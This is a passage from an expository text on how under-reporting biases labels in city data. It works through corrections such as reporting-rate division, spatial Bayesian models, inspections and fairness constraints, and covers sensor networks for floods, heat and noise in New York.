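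Removal is the right outcome for measuring that gap, which concerns how the county treats families, but a poor one for testing the researchers' further claim that the tool reduced errors for both Black and white children. They counted an investigation as a false positive if no removal followed and a dismissed call as a false negative if a removal followed, so an investigation that got a neglected child help at home would count as an error.

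### Shelter use as a label for homelessness

The same county has faced a similar problem with homelessness. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, developed with the county, that predicts which people facing eviction will become homeless. It was meant to help offer rental assistance to those at greatest risk instead of to whoever applied first. The model did at least 20 percent better than simpler ways of setting priorities.

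The county cannot observe everyone who loses a home, so shelter use over the following 12 months serves as the label. People who sleep in their cars or on a friend's sofa count as housed. Many of them do reach a shelter eventually, when the friend runs out of patience or the car breaks down, and for this reason a long label period helps. If a share $u$ of homeless people would ever use a shelter, and they enter at a constant rate after an average wait of $\tau$ months, a label period of $m$ months captures

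$$u\left(1-e^{-m/\tau}\right).$$

Suppose everyone in two groups would eventually use a shelter, but people in the first group have nowhere else to go and wait one month on average, while people in the second have relatives to stay with and wait eight months. A label that counts shelter use within three months would capture 95 percent of the first group and 31 percent of the second, and a model trained on it would greatly underestimate the second group's risk. A 12-month label would capture nearly all of the first group and 78 percent of the second, so the longer period makes the label both more complete and less biased.

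The analyst must wait a year for each label, so the newest evictions can't be used for training. A shelter stay eleven months after an eviction may also have nothing to do with it. Waiting longer doesn't change $u$, because someone who spends the whole year in a car still counts as housed.

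## Statistical corrections for under-reporting

Waiting longer for a label catches cases that enter the records late, but not those that never enter them. The records alone can't show how many of those there are. If $q(x)$ is the share of places with a report and nobody reports an event that didn't happen, any reporting rate $r(x)$ between $q(x)$ and 1 fits the data perfectly, because the analyst can always set

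$$p(x)=\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}.$$

Every correction therefore needs either data from outside the reports or an assumption about how events and reporting behave. The simplest need only a reporting rate for each area, while others need a map, a set of inspections or a separate measurement of the event.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

If police record 100 burglaries in a district and a survey suggests that victims there report 40 percent, dividing 100 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 250 burglaries. When the analyst uses an estimated rate $\hat r$ and the true rate is $r$, the corrected count is on average $r/\hat r$ times the true number. If victims really report 20 percent of crimes and the analyst uses 30 percent, the result is a third too low. If the analyst uses 10 percent, it is twice the true number. With a true rate of 80 percent, the same ten-point errors would change the result by only 11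 to 14 percent, so this correction is least reliable where reporting rates are lowest, which is also where the counts most need correcting.

Survey samples are often too small to estimate reporting rates precisely. In the Bogotá survey's district with the lowest reporting rate, about 66 victims answered and about 13 percent said they had reported the crime. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 23 percent, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 430 to 1,400 crimes.

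The rate also has to cover every step at which cases drop out. The victimization survey's rate doesn't account for crimes that police hear about but never record. If police record two-thirds of the violent crimes they hear about, dividing their records by the survey's rate will recover only two-thirds of the violent crime. A single rate covering both reporting and recording, such as the one Wu and Frias-Martinez use, would avoid this undercount, but no survey measures it.

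*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) uses the survey's reporting rates to correct a different number, the chance that a crime leads to an arrest. If police make an arrest for half of the assaults in their files, but victims report only half of assaults, then about a quarter of all assaults lead to an arrest. The paper estimates reporting rates from the characteristics of each incident. A more flexible statistical model gave similar results for most offenses, which supports the choice of model but does not rule out errors from factors the survey did not measure. The paper warns that omitted variables and victims' faulty recollections could both distort the rates.

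An analyst who trains a model can apply the correction to individual rows, but giving reported failures more weight is not enough. In the earlier area A, 200 of 1,000 buildings lose heat and tenants report 60 of the failures. Weighting each reported failure by $1/0.3$ produces the right total of 200 positives, but the 140 unreported failures are still counted among the 940 negatives, so the model learns a failure rate of $200/1{,}140$, or 17.5 percent. To get 20 percent, the analyst must also subtract those 140 from the negatives, which amounts to counting each report as 3.33 positives and minus 2.33 negatives. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which studies pregnancies mentioned in police accounts of car crashes, describes the same error. When its analysis only gave the recorded pregnancies more weight, incomplete recording seemed hardly to matter, because the unrecorded pregnancies remained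 in the comparison group.

False reports cause another problem, because dividing by the reporting rate inflates them too. In the earlier boiler example, 100 boilers were dangerous, and the city received 50 true reports and 99 false ones. Dividing all 149 reports by the correct reporting rate of one-half gives an estimate of 298 dangerous boilers.

### Learning from the neighbors

Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate still gives zero for a place with no reports, however low its reporting rate. But floodwater crosses census tract boundaries, so a tract with no reports has probably flooded too if all its neighbors have flood reports. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) used this idea to model New York's 311 flood reports in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*.

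In the model, each tract is either flooded or dry, but nobody observes this directly. The data record only whether a tract has any reports. A tract is more likely to flood if the tracts next to it do. Only flooded tracts produce reports, and each does so with probability $\psi$, which depends on its population, income, education, racial makeup, age and home ownership.

The part about neighbors comes from physics, where it is called an Ising model and describes how magnetic atoms line up with those around them. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if neighbor $j$ is flooded and $-1$ if it is dry. Before looking at a tract's own reports, its chance of being flooded is

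$$\pi=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-2\left(\theta_0+\theta_1\sum_j s_j\right)\right]},$$

where $\theta_0$ reflects how common flooding is and $\theta_1$ how strongly neighbors resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, Agostini and colleagues estimated $\theta_1$ at about 0.15. Each neighbor that is flooded instead of dry then multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A tract with six neighbors that has a 10 percent chance of flooding when all six are dry has about an 80 percent chance when all six are flooded.

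If nobody in the tract reports a flood, Bayes' theorem lowers this probability, as it did for buildings without heating complaints:

$$P(\text{flooded}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{\pi(1-\psi)}{\pi(1-\psi)+(1-\pi)}.$$

When people report 30 percent of floods, the absence of a report lowers a prior probability of flooding of 0.8 only to 0.74, and a prior of 0.1 to 0.07. When people report 90 percent of floods, the absence of a report lowers the 0.8 prior to 0.29.

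Because the neighbors' true states are also unknown, the computer applies these formulas repeatedly, starting with a random guess about which tracts flooded. In each round, it redraws each tract's state in turn, given the tract's reports and the current guesses about its neighbors, and re-estimates the reporting rates from the tracts it currently treats as flooded. After many thousands of rounds, a tract's estimated probability of having flooded is the share of rounds in which it was drawn as flooded.

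#### The Hurricane Ida test

Agostini and colleagues trained the model on reports from about the first four hours, when 177 of the city's 2,221 tracts had at least one. They then predicted which tracts would have flood reports over the rest of the week, and 346 did. They also tested the model on simulated storms, where they knew which tracts without reports had flooded. The table compares the model with a version that gives every tract the same reporting rate and with two simpler methods: the share of a tract's neighbors with a report, and a Gaussian process, a standard way to smooth a map.

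| | AUC on later reports after Ida | AUC on simulated floods in silent tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial model, reporting rates vary | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Spatial model, one reporting rate | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbors with a report | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process | 0.629 | 0.501 |

Both spatial models predicted the later reports somewhat better than the simpler methods did. But the predictions were scored against reports rather than floods, so identifying a flooded tract whose residents never call 311 does not improve a model's score. Letting reporting rates vary did not change the AUC, although it matters a great deal for deciding where to send help.

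In the simulations, varying the rates clearly helped. However, the researchers generated the floods and reports from the model they were testing, so the simulations show how well it works when its assumptions are true. Even then, its AUC was 0.64, which means it only weakly predicted which tracts without reports had flooded.

The researchers also asked who would benefit if the city inspected the 100 silent tracts with the highest estimated chance of flooding. When the model assumed one reporting rate for everyone, non-white residents and people without a high school degree got less than their share of inspections. When the model let the rates vary, the demographics of the inspected tracts were much closer to those of silent tracts overall. This change largely follows from the model's estimate that areas with more people from these two groups report less, so it is not separate evidence that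 the estimate is right. A proportional share is also not necessarily the correct one. Agostini and colleagues note that Ida's deaths were very unevenly spread across social groups, and if the flooding was too, some neighborhoods needed more than a proportional share.

The analysis combined Ida with two other storms, Ophelia and Henri, to get steadier reporting rates. On average, the estimated reporting rate for white residents was 24 percent higher than for Black residents, 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 percent higher than for Asian residents.

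The method is weakest where nobody in a whole district files a report. Each flooded tract there is surrounded by other tracts without reports, so the model may classify the district as dry. The demographic part of the model can correct this only if the reasons people don't report are correlated with traits such as income or age. The method also needs events that spread, as floods do, because a broken boiler is poor evidence about the boiler next door.

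### Combining complaints with scheduled inspections

A city with some inspection data can use it alongside geography to correct for under-reporting. Balachandar and colleagues trained a model on 9,615,863 reports of 139 kinds of problem from 2021 to 2023, together with 1,041,415 inspections that covered only five kinds: streets, parks, rodents, food establishments and consumer complaints about businesses. Its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with later inspection ratings as those of a model trained on reports alone.

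The model has two connected parts. One predicts the condition of each tract for each kind of problem, using a graph neural network, which passes information between adjacent tracts so that they tend to get similar predictions. The other predicts whether residents will report the problem, given the condition and the tract's demographics. Leaving out a term that stops the predictions from growing too large, training minimizes

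$$L=L_{\text{reports}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{ratings}},$$

where $L_{\text{reports}}$ measures errors in predicting reports, $L_{\text{ratings}}$ measures errors in predicting inspectors' ratings, and $\gamma$ sets their relative importance. Where inspectors have rated a street, the model knows its condition and can learn how reporting varies among streets in the same state. It then applies that pattern to places that nobody has inspected.

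For the 134 kinds of problem without any ratings, the model uses the average reporting pattern of the five kinds that have them. This improved predictions in simulations, but the researchers had given every kind of simulated problem a similar reporting pattern. Real patterns may differ much more, as the conflicting results for trees and heating suggest.

#### Removing inspections that followed a complaint

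The ratings can correct for reporting bias only if complaints did not decide where inspectors went. Balachandar and colleagues concluded that four kinds of inspection already met this condition. For rodent inspections, they had to guess which visits were scheduled, so they counted the inspections in each tract each week and kept only those in tracts at or above the median count. On a map, the remaining inspections formed tight clusters, as one would expect from inspectors working through a block.

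This is a sensible rule, but it will keep some inspections it should remove. If ten tenants in one tract complain about rats in the same week, the ten visits look like a scheduled sweep. Any complaint inspections left in the data will make complaints seem better at predicting rats than they are. Rodents were also the only one of the five problems for which complaints predicted the ratings well. There are good reasons to think rat complaints are informative, but these inspections may explain part of the difference between rodents and the other four problems.

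#### When inspections alone are enough

The 5.3-fold gain comes almost entirely from having inspections, not from combining them with complaints. A model trained only on inspection ratings had a correlation of 0.522 with later ratings, compared with 0.530 for the full model, a difference well within the margin of error. Even the actual complaints from the test period had a correlation of only 0.018 with the ratings from that period, so a perfect forecast of complaints would provide almost no information about conditions.

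Balachandar and colleagues then discarded more and more of the ratings to see when complaints become useful. For rodents, the full model still predicted later ratings when few were left to train on, while the model without complaints performed close to random guessing. For the other four problems, complaints helped little no matter how few ratings were left. To make the full model work with so few ratings, the researchers also added a penalty that pushed it toward predicting more reports where conditions are worse. That assumption is reasonable for rats, but the model relies on it in place of the missing ratings.

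In the combined data, when each trait is considered separately, richer and whiter tracts report more often than others under the same conditions. When the model includes all the traits together, both relationships reverse, while denser and better-educated tracts still report more. Tracts with more renters report more either way, whereas Agostini and colleagues found that tracts with more homeowners did. An agency that uses such coefficients to correct its data should expect them to change with the kind of problem and the traits included in the model.

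### Measurements that the bias does not touch

Sometimes there are no inspections, but there is a side measurement that has nothing to do with who reports. Vishnubhatla and colleagues use such measurements to estimate how far American counties misstate their losses from disasters. Their model is

$$Y_{\text{obs}}=Y_{\text{true}}+\alpha A,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the county's reporting is biased and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the error.

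The method first uses a neural network to summarize each disaster's severity from the side measurements, leaving out the reported losses. A second network then gives each county a bias score based on a pattern in the reported losses that severity doesn't explain. Finally, the researchers match high-scoring counties with low-scoring ones that had similar disasters. The average difference in reported losses between matched counties is the estimate of $\alpha$.

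These corrections depend on side measurements that are free of the reporting bias. A satellite image of flooded land probably is, because the satellite passes over whether or not the county has the staff to survey the damage. In a city, street flood sensors would be a good candidate unless officials placed them where residents complained most. The measurements must also be informative about the damage. If satellite images don't show flooded basements, two counties may look like a good match when one had far more damage.

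The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with a known error. When the true value of $\alpha$ was 1, the average estimates ranged from 0.74 to 1.29. When it was 10, they were all too low, ranging from 7.6 to 9.2. The researchers then added artificial errors to data from two real experiments, on health insurance and job training.

| True error | Estimates, health insurance data | Estimates, job training data |
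|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 5 | 4.3–4.4 | 3.3–3.8 |
| 10 | 7.5–7.8 | 6.5–7.6 |

Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe the insurance results as accurate, which somewhat overstates them. Their method distinguishes large errors from small ones, but it overestimates small errors and underestimates large ones. On the job training data with a true error of 10, a simpler method that didn't use the side measurements estimated 12.0, which is closer than their method's estimate.

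Nobody knows the true losses behind the real disaster data from 2016 to 2023, so there is nothing to check the estimates against. The paper also reports the absolute size of each county's difference from its matches, which hides whether the county reported too much or too little. Absolute differences never cancel out, so ordinary variation between counties would look like bias even if every county reported perfectly. The paper's text ranks floods as the most distorted kind of disaster, but the caption to its chart ranks wildfires first. These results might help to decide which counties to audit, but they are not good enough to correct any county's figures.

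### Fairness constraints as a correction

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show that requiring equal opportunity can sometimes let a model overcome biased labels without any estimate of the bias. Equal opportunity is a fairness rule under which the model must identify the same share of positives in each group.

Suppose that half the buildings in a city have a bad boiler, and that 80 percent of these lose heat, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Tenants report every failure in well-reported neighborhoods but only 40 percent in under-reported ones, so just 32 percent of the buildings with bad boilers there have a failure on record. A model trained on these records to label each building "failure" or "no failure" with as few mistakes as possible will flag the buildings with bad boilers in the well-reported neighborhoods and no buildings in the others.

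Equal opportunity rules this out, because the model would catch most recorded failures in one group and none in the other. Its remaining choices are essentially to flag bad boilers everywhere or to treat all buildings alike. Flagging bad boilers everywhere, which is the right answer, wins if the well-reported group is large enough. Let $g$ be the under-reported group's share of buildings, $r$ its reporting rate and $e$ the error rate of the best possible model, here 0.2. In this notation, Blum and Stangl's condition for biased labels becomes

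$$(1-g)(1-2e)+g\bigl(2r(1-e)-1\bigr)>0.$$

If a quarter of the buildings are in under-reported neighborhoods, the left side is 0.36 and the model recovers the right answer. If three-quarters are, the left side is $-0.12$ and the model flags no buildings. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that such conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where some buildings are harder to predict than others and, if the best model is fair and sufficiently robust, to a much wider range of data.

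Equalized odds, a fairness rule that requires groups to have equal rates of false alarms as well as of detected failures, fails when labels are biased. The best model correctly flags many failures that tenants never reported, and the records count each of them as a false alarm. Reweighting the data until both groups have the same share of positives can work, but not if some buildings are also missing from the data. For example, if 300 of 1,200 buildings lost heat, tenants report half of those failures, and two-thirds of the buildings without a failure are missing, the data contain 150 recorded failures among 600 buildings. That is 25 percent, the same as the true share, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the failures have the wrong label.

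Blum and Stangl assume that the true failure rate is the same in both groups. A city that knew this would already know that any difference in complaints came from reporting, which is the main difficulty. They acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings. The theorem would not apply to the earlier example of areas A and B, where the true rates are 20 and 12 percent.

These corrections also assume that within the under-reported group, every failure is equally likely to go unreported. This is why equal opportunity can be useful in training even though it can be misleading as a check. If the reported failures are a random sample of all failures, a model catches the same share of both. If tenants with the worst landlords don't report, the two shares differ, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity in the recorded data while missing most of the failures in those tenants' buildings.

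### What an agency can do

#### Inspect a random sample

An agency that inspects randomly chosen places, whether or not anyone has complained, can estimate $p$ directly. Suppose the city inspects 200 random buildings in each of areas A and B. It should find about 40 failures in A and 24 in B, a gap that chance would rarely produce if failures were equally common in both areas. This suggests that ranking the areas by complaints, which puts B first, is wrong. Because 6 percent of A's buildings have a report on record, the city can also estimate A's reporting rate at 30 percent, with a plausible range from about 24 to 40 percent.

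The sample should include places that a model predicts are safe, which the Washington rat test did not. It can include more places from neighborhoods suspected of under-reporting, as long as the agency knows each building's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Inspectors should record which visits were random so nobody has to guess later, as Balachandar and colleagues did with the rodent file. Four hundred inspections can test any of the corrections above, though they won't show which individual buildings are cold.

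#### Rank by when the problem probably began

Even without inspections, a city can change the order in which it responds to problems. If it responds in the order people report them, neighborhoods that report slowly get slower repairs. The city can instead take the date of each problem's first report, subtract the average reporting delay of $1/\lambda$ days that Liu and colleagues estimate from duplicate reports, and rank problems by the resulting date.

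Suppose crews clear fallen limbs only after someone reports them. Someone in Elm Park, where the reporting rate is 0.3 a day, reports a limb on Monday, and someone in Mill Hill, where the rate is 0.05 a day, reports one on Thursday. The Elm Park limb probably fell about three days before its report and the Mill Hill limb about twenty, so crews should clear the Mill Hill limb first if the two are equally dangerous. The estimated delays are too uncertain to decide between two trees with similar priority. Reordering the queue also doesn't help with limbs that nobody reports.

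A city can go further by changing how many crews each neighborhood has. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, study how to set the response times a city promises for problems such as potholes and fallen trees. They separate dividing the budget between neighborhoods from scheduling individual jobs, and work out when treating neighborhoods more equally makes responses much slower overall.

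#### Calculate what would reverse the decision

An agency with no outside data can still calculate how unequal reporting would have to be to make its decision wrong. Areas A and B each have 1,000 buildings, with 60 recorded failures in A and 84 in B. B has 1.4 times as many recorded failures, so it also has more actual failures unless its tenants are at least 1.4 times as likely as A's to report one. The table shows how many failures each area would actually have at different reporting rates.

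| | B reports 30% | B reports 50% | B reports 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A reports 30%** | 200 and 280 | 200 and 168 | 200 and 120 |
| **A reports 50%** | 120 and 280 | 120 and 168 | 120 and 120 |
| **A reports 70%** | 86 and 280 | 86 and 168 | 86 and 120 |

*Counting the Uncounted* uses this kind of grid for its crash data. Police may be more likely to mention a pregnancy when the crash was serious, which would make pregnancy look more dangerous than it is. Nobody knows how often they mention it, so the paper tries many combinations of recording rates for serious and minor crashes and reports the full range of results instead of a single corrected figure. Because pregnancy is rare among people in crashes, the arithmetic is roughly the same as for the two areas. If pregnancies appeared twice as often in records of serious crashes as in records of minor ones, and police were twice as likely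 to mention them in serious crashes, correcting for this would remove the whole association.

The calculation is only useful if the agency compares the tipping point with what is known about reporting. Liu and colleagues found that some New York neighborhoods report tree problems three times as quickly as others, so differences in reporting alone could easily produce a ratio of 1.4. If B had six times as many recorded failures as A, the city could send its inspectors to B with some confidence. With a ratio of 1.4, it should split the inspections between A and B, choose some of the buildings at random and use the results to decide where to inspect next.

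## Sensors and cameras for floods, heating, noise and street damage

Random inspections often miss problems that don't last. A street can flood and drain before an inspector gets there, and a landlord can turn the heat on for the visit. A device on the street or in the apartment can take readings day and night. These readings are automatically logged outcomes, so they don't depend on anyone deciding to report a problem.

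Devices still miss events. Let $c(x)$ be the share of events that happen within range of a device, $u(x)$ the share of those that happen while it is working, and $h(x)$ the share of the remaining events that push a reading past the threshold. The share of all events that reach the log is then

$$c(x)\,u(x)\,h(x),$$

which takes the place of the reporting rate. If 10 percent of floods happen near a sensor, the sensor is working during 80 percent of those, and 90 percent of the rest are deep enough to register, the log contains about 7 percent of floods. Residents may well report more than that. But the operator of a network knows where the devices are and when they stopped working, and so can tell a dry street from a street without data. Nobody can do that with 311 records.

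### How a FloodNet sensor measures water

FloodNet is a network of flood sensors that universities and city agencies run in New York. Mydlarz, Challagonda and colleagues (2023), in *FloodNet*, describe how it works. Each sensor sits about three meters up a post, usually one that holds a street sign, and points straight down. It sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo. If sound travels at speed $v$ and the echo takes $t$ seconds, the distance to the surface below is $vt/2$. Water on the street shortens that distance, so the depth is

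$$D_t = z_{\text{night}} - z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the current distance and $z_{\text{night}}$ is the usual distance to dry ground. If the ground is normally 3,000 mm away and the latest reading is 2,850 mm, there are 150 mm of water.

About once a minute, the sensor takes seven measurements and sends their median, so that one stray echo doesn't distort the reading. Every morning, the system recalculates the distance to dry ground as the median of the past three nights' readings. If those readings vary too much, perhaps because the street flooded, it keeps the previous day's value.

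Sunlight causes the largest errors. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the device corrects for temperature with a built-in thermometer. In direct sun, the thermometer gets hotter than the air, so the device overestimates the distance to the ground and reports a negative depth. Over one week, 46 sensors above dry ground had an average daytime error of −12 mm, and the worst error was −73 mm. The system sets every depth below 10 mm to zero, which removes negative depths but can also hide shallow floods. With the average error, 20 mm of water on a sunny afternoon would be measured as 8 mm and recorded as zero. Deep floods would still register, but high tides can cause shallow floods on sunny days.

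Dogs, bicycles and trash bags also shorten the distance to the nearest surface. The system uses three filters to remove them:

- The first removes any rise faster than 254 mm a minute. The fastest rise that Mydlarz and colleagues report was 91 mm a minute, during Hurricane Ida.
- The second removes "blips", in which the depth jumps for one reading and then returns to about where it was. For three readings in a row, the middle one is a blip if $|D_3-D_1|/|D_2-D_1|$ is below 0.1. A dog might produce depths of 0, 200 and 0 mm, which give a ratio of 0. The start of a flood might produce 0, 20 and 45 mm, which give 2.25.
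- The third removes "boxes", in which the depth jumps from zero and then stays within 10 percent of its new level, as it would if somebody left a trash bag under the sensor.

Mydlarz and colleagues define an event as one or more consecutive readings above 10 mm. They sorted the 6,641 events from October 2020 to May 2023 by hand and checked which ones the filters removed.

| Cause | Events | Left after filtering |
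|---|---|---|
| Flood | 360 | 360 |
| Snow | 7 | 7 |
| Blip | 4,641 | 343 |
| Box | 812 | 284 |
| Mixture of blips and boxes | 597 | 404 |
| Other noise | 224 | 205 |

The filters removed no floods, but only 22 percent of the remaining events were floods, and the rest were false alerts. The public dataset, NYC Open Data's *FloodNet*, therefore includes only events that a team member has checked. The published floods should be reliable, but live alerts go out before anyone can check them. In a 2021 trial, the team sent alerts only for depths above 76 mm.

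The hand count also misses floods that look like noise to both a person and the filters. If the three readings spanned more than six minutes, the blip filter kept the middle one when it had rained in the previous hour. It had no similar check for tides, so it could remove a brief tidal flood on a dry day from the record of a sensor with a poor connection.

### What the flood sensors add to 311

By 2026 the FloodNet network had 400 sensors and had recorded more than 2,400 floods, according to NYU Tandon's *FloodNet NYC Reaches 400 Sensors, Providing Citywide View of Street-Level Flooding*. Before it existed, city agencies had to rely on 911 calls and social media to learn which streets were flooded during a storm. When Ida hit in 2021, FloodNet alerted the city's emergency managers to flooding in Gowanus, Brooklyn, 50 minutes before any other source did.

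The sensors are even more useful for floods so routine that residents are unlikely to report each one to 311. On one block of Beach 84th Street in the Rockaways, a sensor recorded 121 tidal floods in 17 months, including 13 in a single week.

That one sensor recorded about a third of the floods in the network's first two and a half years. FloodNet reports another 77 floods from Howard Beach, also in coastal Queens. A model trained on the pooled record would therefore learn a lot about tides on a few low-lying blocks and much less about where heavy rain floods the rest of the city.

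FloodNet's printed neighborhood reports show the monthly number of floods detected by sensors next to the number of 311 flood complaints. The counts measure different things, because complaints can come from blocks without a sensor, and a sensor can record 11 mm of water that bothered nobody. To estimate a reporting rate, an analyst could take the floods above a chosen depth at one sensor and count how many drew a 311 complaint from the same block that day. If 12 of 60 did, the rate would be 20 percent, but only for floods on that block.

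### What the flood sensors miss

Most posts stand on sidewalks. A sensor there can't detect water in the road until it rises over the curb, which is usually about 150 mm high. The city's flood maps count about 100 mm of water as shallow flooding, so a road can flood by the city's definition while the sensor beside it records nothing.

FloodNet also warns that its data leave out basements and building interiors. This is a serious gap because most of the people Ida killed in New York City were in basement apartments. Water can enter a basement through a drain while the sidewalk outside stays dry. A city that used the depth of street flooding as its only outcome could send help to an empty intersection under deep water and miss the homes where people were in danger.

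The early network lost many readings. Over about six months, the servers received more than 75 percent of the readings from eight of 21 sensors, but only 35 to 46 percent from six others. Scattered losses do little harm, because if 40 percent of readings get through and each loss is independent, the chance of losing all ten readings from a ten-minute flood is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent. Long outages are much worse. In February 2023, two gateways (the radio receivers that pass readings to the internet) failed and disrupted eight sensors. A storm can flood a street and cut off a gateway's power at the same time. Mydlarz and colleagues planned to switch to cellular connections and to store readings on the device until it could send them.

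FloodNet chooses sensor locations partly by request and partly by an index that multiplies predicted flooding, population density and social vulnerability. Requests can bring back some of the bias in 311 data, because a well-organized neighborhood is more likely to ask for a sensor. The index doesn't depend on who asks, but it gives low priority to any place where the flood map wrongly predicts dry streets.

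### Floods in dashcam images

Cars go to many places that have no sensor. *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 926,212 dashboard camera images taken in New York on September 29, 2023, when a storm flooded much of the city. Most of the images came from rideshare drivers, and the company that supplied the images had blurred pedestrians and license plates.

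For each image, the researchers asked Cambrian, a general model that answers questions about pictures, "Does this image show more than a foot of standing water?" They had not trained the model on floods. It answered yes for 0.2 percent of the images, or roughly 1,850. A researcher then checked 500 of these and 500 of the others by eye, and found floods in 65.8 percent of the first group and 0.6 percent of the second.

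Franchi and colleagues call missed floods extremely rare, which is true as a share of all images but not as a share of flooded images. The model correctly flagged about 1,200 flooded images. In a sample of 500 images it had not flagged, three (0.6 percent) showed flooding, which suggests it missed about 5,500 among all 924,000 unflagged images and found fewer than one in five of the flooded ones. Because this estimate rests on three images, the share it found could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percent. A city that wanted to know how many flooded images the model misses would need to check many more of the unflagged ones.

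The second stage of the method estimates $r_c$, the share of images in census tract $c$ that truly show flooding. If the image model flags a share $\theta_1$ of flooded images and a share $\theta_0$ of dry ones, then

$$P(\text{flagged}\mid c)=\theta_1 r_c+\theta_0(1-r_c).$$

This has the same form as the earlier equation for random label noise, where $\theta_1$ was the reporting rate and $\theta_0$ the rate of false reports. Franchi and colleagues assume that both error rates are the same in every tract. With enough images, missed floods then have little effect on the ranking. But if the model misses more floods on badly lit streets, those streets will look drier than they are, and the label bias returns. The method also smooths the estimates across neighboring tracts, as the spatial model of 311 flood reports did.

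The researchers tested the method by fitting it to 30 percent of the images and predicting which tracts would have a confirmed flood in the other 70 percent. The method had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for using each tract's share of flagged images. All the images came from the same storm, so the test doesn't show how well the method would predict flooding in other storms.

#### Comparing the images with complaints

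About a million people live in tracts that the method rates as high-risk. Of these, about 433,000 live in tracts where nobody made a flood-related 311 report about the storm, and 928,000 live in tracts without a FloodNet sensor, even counting sensors the city added later. About 114,000 live in tracts with no 311 report, no sensor and no flooding on the city's stormwater map. This last figure is the paper's headline result, but it includes everyone in those tracts, most of whom probably had no flooding at home. Some of the tracts are also rated high-risk only by estimate, with no confirmed flood image.

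The images are more convincing as a check on who reports. Among tracts with the same estimated flooding, those with higher incomes, more white or Asian residents and more children were more likely to have a 311 report, while those with more Hispanic residents were less likely to have one. Unlike estimates based on the complaints themselves, this comparison uses a measure of flooding that doesn't depend on anyone calling. However, the images come only from where people drive, and drivers turn around at deep water, so the cameras may miss some of the worst floods.

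The share of an image model's flags that are correct also depends heavily on what share of the pictures show floods. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tested a different general model on 13,485 images, of which about 72 percent showed floods. The model found 74 percent of the floods, and 98 percent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the dry scenes. If only one image in a hundred showed a flood, 16 percent of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. A city should therefore test a model on ordinary footage from its own streets before using the flags as labels.

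### Temperature sensors in apartments

New York City makes some landlords install internet-connected thermometers, one in the living room of each apartment. The thermometers record the temperature every hour, and landlords must send the readings to HPD, the city's housing agency, at least every 30 days during the heating season. An analyst can turn the readings into labels by counting the hours below the legal minimum. The analyst also needs weather records, because the daytime minimum applies only on cold days.

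These readings could settle many doubts about heating complaints by showing how long the heat was off before anyone called and whether it went off again after the inspector left.

But the city uses past violations and complaints to decide where the thermometers go. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, HPD chooses 50 buildings a year. A building normally qualifies only if, in each of the past two winters, it had heat violations and complaints from at least two apartments. HPD then takes the buildings with the most violations and breaks ties by the share of apartments that complained. Since heat violations usually begin with a complaint, a cold building where nobody calls has almost no chance of being chosen.

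A building may not be chosen even if its tenants complain persistently. The New York City Comptroller identified 901 buildings whose tenants had complained more than five times every winter for seven years. The city had issued no violations and taken no other enforcement action in about 180 of them. The selection rule therefore makes sense for pursuing landlords with a bad record, but it can't produce data that represent the city's apartments.

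#### Have the thermometers worked?

The Comptroller reports that in the winters from 2022 to 2024, heat complaints fell by 46 percent in the year after a building joined the program, compared with 63 percent from 2017 to 2021. The office suspects that landlords were slow to comply, and tenants described long delays before the devices arrived.

Neither figure shows that the thermometers made apartments warmer. HPD picks buildings after unusually bad winters, and many of them would probably have had fewer complaints the next year anyway. In the later period, complaints also fell by 62 percent after ordinary violations. Tenants may call less because they assume the device is already reporting the cold. The program collects the temperatures themselves, which would be a much better outcome measure.

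The main weakness of indoor temperature sensors is that the landlord keeps the records. Tenants can refuse a sensor, and those who distrust their landlord have good reason to refuse, because hourly temperatures may reveal when somebody is home. A sensor in the living room also misses a cold bedroom, and a space heater can make a room with a broken radiator appear to meet the legal heat requirement while increasing the risk of fire. In 2022, a space heater started a fire that killed 17 people at Twin Parks in the Bronx, where tenants had complained of the cold.

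The city changed the program in 2023. HPD now has to select 50 buildings every year instead of every two years, and its inspectors must confirm that the devices are in place. They visit at least twice a month without waiting for a complaint, although HPD can stop these visits after January in some cases. Their findings depend less on callers than ordinary violation records do, but the visits cover only buildings that earlier callers helped to select.

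### Noise that ends before the inspector arrives

Noise is the most common subject of 311 complaints in New York, but the complaints are a poor guide to what people hear. *SONYC* (Bello, Silva and colleagues, 2018) cites a city health study in which residents named traffic, sirens and construction as the most disruptive sources. The 311 complaints from the same period were mostly about parties, loud talking, televisions and car alarms. People in Manhattan were more than twice as likely to complain as those in other boroughs, although the study found that noise had similar effects in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx.

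The Sounds of New York City project, or SONYC, put microphones on buildings and light poles to measure loudness continuously. In a study around Washington Square, Bello and colleagues counted an event when the level rose 10 decibels above the background, the threshold for a suspected violation under the city's noise code and a tenfold increase in sound energy. They defined the background as the average level over a two-hour window. This works well for a jackhammer but badly for steady noise. If a ventilation fan runs all night, the average soon rises to the level of the fan, and the method stops counting events although the noise continues.

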